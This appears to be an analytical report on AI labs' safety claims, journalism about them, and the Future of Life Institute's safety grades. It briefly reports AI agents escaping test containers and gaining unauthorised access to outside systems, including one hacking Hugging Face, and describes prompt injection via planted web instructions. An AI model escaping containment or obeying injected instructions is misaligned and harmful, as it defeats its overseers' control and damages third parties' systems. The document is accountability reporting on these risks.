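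SB 1047's shutdown requirement looks different after the events of 2026. That summer OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped its digital container during a security test and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In September it told two House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI hadn't objected to the requirement in its 2024 letter, and an automatic system may go beyond what the bill required. Still, two years after the veto, lawmakers were again relying on a letter from the company to learn how it would stop its systems.

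### Anthropic's launches and deals

Ghaffary's report on Anthropic's October 2024 launch of "computer use" shows how a news story can repeat a safety claim without anyone testing it. The feature let Claude look at a user's screen, move the cursor, click and type. In NDTV's *Anthropic's New AI Tool Analyses Your Screen And Acts On Your Behalf* (2024), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, tells her that Anthropic has red-teamed the feature and limited what it may do. The company said it would steer users away from activities such as creating accounts and using government websites.

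Ghaffary raises some doubts herself. She compares the tool with Recall, a Microsoft feature that recorded what people did on their computers and drew a backlash over hacking, and she notes that an AI's mistakes matter more when it can act. But no outsider in the story has tested the safeguards, and Kaplan doesn't say what the red-teaming found.

Anthropic said in its launch post, *Developing a computer use model*, that it had assessed the new model under its RSP and kept it at ASL-2, a formal safety claim that Ghaffary leaves out. Version 2.0 of the policy had taken effect only a week earlier. The post also has a more specific warning than anything in her article. Because Claude reads whatever is on the screen, an attacker could use a technique called prompt injection, planting instructions on a web page to trick Claude into doing something the user never asked for. Anthropic told developers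 to take precautions.

Anthropic argued that it was better to release computer use now, while its models were fairly weak, and deal with the problems before the stakes rose. The argument had some merit, since Claude scored only 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people generally score 70 to 75 per cent. It is also very convenient for a company with a product to launch, because it presents early release as a precaution. Anthropic has since extended the idea, inviting people in *Put Claude to work on your computer* to let Claude operate their machines while they are out. In 2024 Ghaffary had listed human oversight at various steps among the safeguards that developers could add, but users can't provide much of it while they are away from their computers.

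Her reports on deals have less to do with safety. In August 2026 Ghaffary and three colleagues reported that Anthropic was in talks to buy the start-up Decart for $6 billion. The headline on Fortune's page includes the phrase "said in talks", which news agencies generally use when their sources are unnamed. Even if the sources are accurate, the talks could collapse.

The named source for a funding story is usually the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), which Ghaffary may or may not have worked on, cites Anthropic's announcement of the investment. Such a report can establish how much investors paid and when. Twelve days after the announcement, Anthropic replaced its RSP and made its promise to pause conditional. The report shows how much money investors had staked on the company's growth by then, though not that they asked for the change.

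Share listings could produce better evidence. In June 2026, Ghaffary and Bailey Lipschultz reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, a week after Anthropic. By 10 November, Anthropic's *Announcements* page had news of a roadshow, a series of meetings where a company pitches its shares to investors. Companies are liable for misleading investors in a share prospectus, so a safety claim there carries a risk that one in an interview doesn't.

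Ghaffary also interviewed Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, on stage in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei Talks the Future of Claude* (2026) lists the subjects as new models, commercial strategy and the company's relations with the US government, and doesn't mention safety.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Ghaffary's confirmed stories on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have little to do with safety promises. But they help readers judge her unnamed sources, because later events showed whether some of what those sources told her was accurate.

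In November 2024 she reported with Rachel Metz, Dina Bass and Julia Love that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. NDTV's copy of the article cites two people who said that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had missed the company's targets, and three who said that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two more described Anthropic's difficulties with Claude 3.5 Opus. One of them said that the model beat its predecessor, but not by enough to justify its size and cost.

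There was also public evidence about Anthropic. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, and others noticed that the company had removed promises that 3.5 Opus was "coming soon" from parts of its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision. OpenAI declined to comment. Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress, though managers could still have hoped for more.

The story is some evidence, though from only one case, against the suspicion that labs blame safety testing when a product isn't ready. Anthropic's model was late and disappointing, and a safety excuse would have made the company look good, but its spokesperson didn't offer one when a reporter asked about the model.

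The insiders were less reliable about the industry's future than about their own projects. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told the reporters that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit", referring to hopes for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Six months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and progress has been very fast since. The reporters had mentioned one way forward, OpenAI's new o1 model, which spent extra time computing before it answered. Even if every unnamed source told the truth, a reader who concluded from the story that labs had years to prepare for dangerous models would have been badly wrong.

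Ghaffary's reporting on Meta was easier to check, and it proved correct. On 8 June 2025 she and three colleagues wrote that Meta was in talks to invest possibly more than $10 billion in Scale AI. By 12 June, when she discussed the deal on TBPN, Meta was taking roughly 49 per cent of the company and hiring its founder, Alex Wang, according to TBPN Digest. Readers usually find out soon whether a deal has happened, but they had no comparable way to find out how much computing power OpenAI had given the Superalignment team.

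## How outside assessments compare with the labs' claims

The critics in Ghaffary's stories, such as Jan Leike on OpenAI and Matthew Yglesias on Anthropic, usually discuss one lab or one decision, and none compares the labs by a common standard. Readers who want that comparison have to look to other writers, who have their own sources and biases.

### The AI Safety Index

The fullest comparison is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the labs. Most are professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. One, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that presses for AI regulation.

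The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Most of it came from documents the companies had published, such as model cards and safety frameworks, and the rest from test scores, outside research and press reports. Staff also sent each company 35 questions about things it might not have made public, such as its rules for whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered, but xAI didn't, though it had answered the previous survey.

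Staff sorted the evidence under 37 headings in six areas. Each reviewer gave the areas they knew about grades from A to F and decided how much each heading should count. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, and averaged those six results to get an overall score.

| Area | What reviewers considered | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
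| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | How the written policy identifies, measures and controls risks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
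| Governance and accountability | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, risks and incidents, and conduct on regulation | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall, July 2026 | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Overall, December 2025 | | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta rose partly because the companies it overtook did worse, since its own grade moved only from D to D+. The letter grades also make some small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 of a point, and the institute still calls its grade a C+ in one passage.

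The ranking partly fits the contrast in Ghaffary's profile between Anthropic and its less cautious rivals. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ on testing for dangerous abilities, the subject of the profile's opening scene. The institute put OpenAI slightly ahead in this area for testing for more kinds of risk and working with a wider range of outside testers.

Reviewers also found that no company had run a controlled trial on the flagship model the panel was grading. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, and one reportedly set off the alarm over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already listed the lack of such a trial as a step backwards for Anthropic. Anthropic has found that long trials go out of date quickly, but without them it would probably have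 to notice a similar danger in another model some other way.

The reliability of the grades depends on what the panel could see. The institute admits that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it couldn't assess how much labs invest in protecting their models' weights, so readers can't infer from Anthropic's B- for its framework whether its ASL-3 security works. A low grade may also reflect secrecy more than carelessness. The institute also concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. A reporter who spends time with a lab's staff has a better chance of observing it.

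The institute isn't a neutral publisher either. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), several of the reviewers share its concerns. The scoring reflects some of these concerns. Of the ten headings under information sharing, one is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Two headings out of 37 can't explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but a reader who opposes a ban has no reason to count a refusal to sign as a safety failing.

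None of the five labs replied to the July grades in Axios' story. The only company that did was Mistral, the French lab that finished last. It said the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also didn't respond to TIME when the first edition appeared in December 2024.

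The panel's harshest finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat, in version 3.0 of its RSP, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The order of events doesn't quite support that. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI had given itself room to relax its requirements in response to a competitor. Anthropic may have made such retreats more respectable, but it didn't start them. Either way, the retreats are evidence against Amodei's "race to the top".

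The panel also found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI talked about safety more reassuringly than their commercial conduct and stance on legislation justified. Ghaffary's stories about OpenAI's computing pledge and its opposition to SB 1047 suggest the same about that company. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute relied partly on investigative journalism for facts that companies hadn't disclosed.

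Staffing might be a better test of a lab's priorities than its policies. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She calls the estimate rough, and it depends on whose work counts as safety. The same ambiguity made OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge hard to check.

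### Disputes at Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Having a safety framework no longer sets a lab apart. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had one, including all five labs that Ghaffary covers. So critics now focus on whether labs follow their policies and publish their test results when they release a model.

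Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The card's first version was short, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities. Google said it had waited because the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google denied this, saying that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

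The dispute was over what Google had promised, not whether the card was late. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on each model, so Google could deny a breach with some justification. The lawmakers' complaint was still reasonable, because a model can do the same harm in its first three weeks whether or not its maker calls it experimental.

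Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and models used inside the company. Google now discloses more about risk than it did in early 2025. The Index panel found Google DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The panel also couldn't tell who at the company, apart from the executives, could stop a release, and it judged that the company had in effect abandoned its pledge to pause.

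xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. Researchers at rival labs objected in public, among them Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release reckless. A competitor's employee has an interest in saying so, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. xAI published a model card the following month, along with a new safety policy.

The Information reported that xAI almost immediately broke that policy with its next release, a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, according to the company's own documents. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had spotted the violation and accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". Of the disputes at the three rivals, this is the clearest case of a broken promise, because it could be proved from those documents without relying on insiders or guessing at motives. Soon afterward, that September, Governor Newsom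 signed SB 53, which will require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California state court. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the lawsuit in June, though it isn't clear whether Ghaffary worked on the story. Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety as it developed Grok. He also says that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on safety problems to its leaders. These are one side's allegations, and Kim, as the plaintiff, has an obvious interest in them.

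The Index panel reached a similar view without drawing on the lawsuit, because it stopped collecting evidence eight days before Bloomberg's story. It found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nothing in the company's framework that ties a dangerous test result to a decision about release. It also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to undress others, including minors, in pictures. xAI ignored the survey, so the panel may have missed work that the company does in private and could have reported by answering.

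The model card for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, listed tests related to chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks but gave almost no results. The omission was more serious than it would have been for Anthropic, because Meta let people download the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights can add safeguards later or withdraw the model, but Meta can't do either with copies people have already downloaded.

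Meta has improved since then. In December 2025 the institute thought Meta's new safety framework might lead to fuller disclosure, and by July 2026 the panel found that Meta was doing more internal and external testing. Reviewers praised the framework's analysis of how someone might misuse a model, but they thought it was weak on chemical and biological dangers. They also complained that Meta does not disclose its danger thresholds and gives its board no power over releases.

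The panel also marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that bars a person from criticising the company. This affects how much outsiders can learn about Meta, since reporters like Ghaffary depend on people willing to talk. A lack of damaging stories about a lab is weak evidence of good conduct if its former employees fear being sued.

### Anthropic and the safety movement

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That decision was more expensive than the one in Ghaffary's profile, where the company delayed a week to wait for test results, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep a limit.

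These limits didn't protect Anthropic from criticism over the war with Iran. When interviewers pressed Amodei on the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. The Index reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements" but gave it credit for having red lines. The profile covers bioweapons tests in detail but doesn't discuss this kind of risk.

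On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

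Coxon had a better claim to be disinterested than most insiders. He told Mills (2026), in the Axios story *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. Yglesias raised the same objection, but Coxon had worked at one of the competing labs. He was predicting how incentives would affect the labs and did not report that Anthropic had broken a promise.

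Coxon's former colleagues made his resignation harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is one man's estimate, but his admission about the plan is more useful because he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has one.

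In 2025, Ghaffary assumed that researchers who came to Anthropic from OpenAI would speak out if the company drifted from its commitments. Coxon wasn't among those early recruits, but he had made the same move and did roughly what she expected. Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic's promise to let staff raise concerns in public has some practical effect.

In a brief first response, the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog. The blog also quotes Amodei telling CNN, five days after the resignation, that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

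Amodei gave a fuller answer in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. His other two steps, agreement among companies in democracies and then agreement with authoritarian governments, depend on other people.

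The promise about evaluators addresses the main weakness in almost every safety claim discussed so far, which is that outsiders have to take the lab's word. Two months earlier, an Index reviewer had complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit". The promise's value depends largely on whether the evaluators may publish findings against Anthropic's wishes. The promise is also unconditional, whereas in the summer Anthropic had backed a pause only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together.

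Pacing, as Amodei describes it, falls well short of what Coxon wanted. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, also thought Amodei had not gone far enough. She pointed to his acknowledgement that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

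On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a Fortune feature (Nolan, 2026), describes the protest as part of a split between the company and the AI safety movement, the researchers and policy experts from whom it drew most of its early staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought a race to the top and remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

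Adler's remark is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the Index because the two judgements concern different things. The panel compared the labs' practices, while Adler's colleagues are asking who is likely to build something uncontrollable, and a careful lab could still be the first to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who worries about the same dangers, takes a position between them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifices and with a safety culture that is relatively strong but, in his view, still inadequate.

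Unlike Ghaffary's profile, Fortune's feature also cites three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. These sources are anonymous, and some may simply miss a smaller company, but they had less reason than Amodei to flatter Anthropic. In an NPR story, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, critics told McQue (2026) that public ownership would put the company's commitment under further strain.

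Anthropic's position on regulation has also become less clear since it cautiously supported SB 1047. In October 2026 Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He found it stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.
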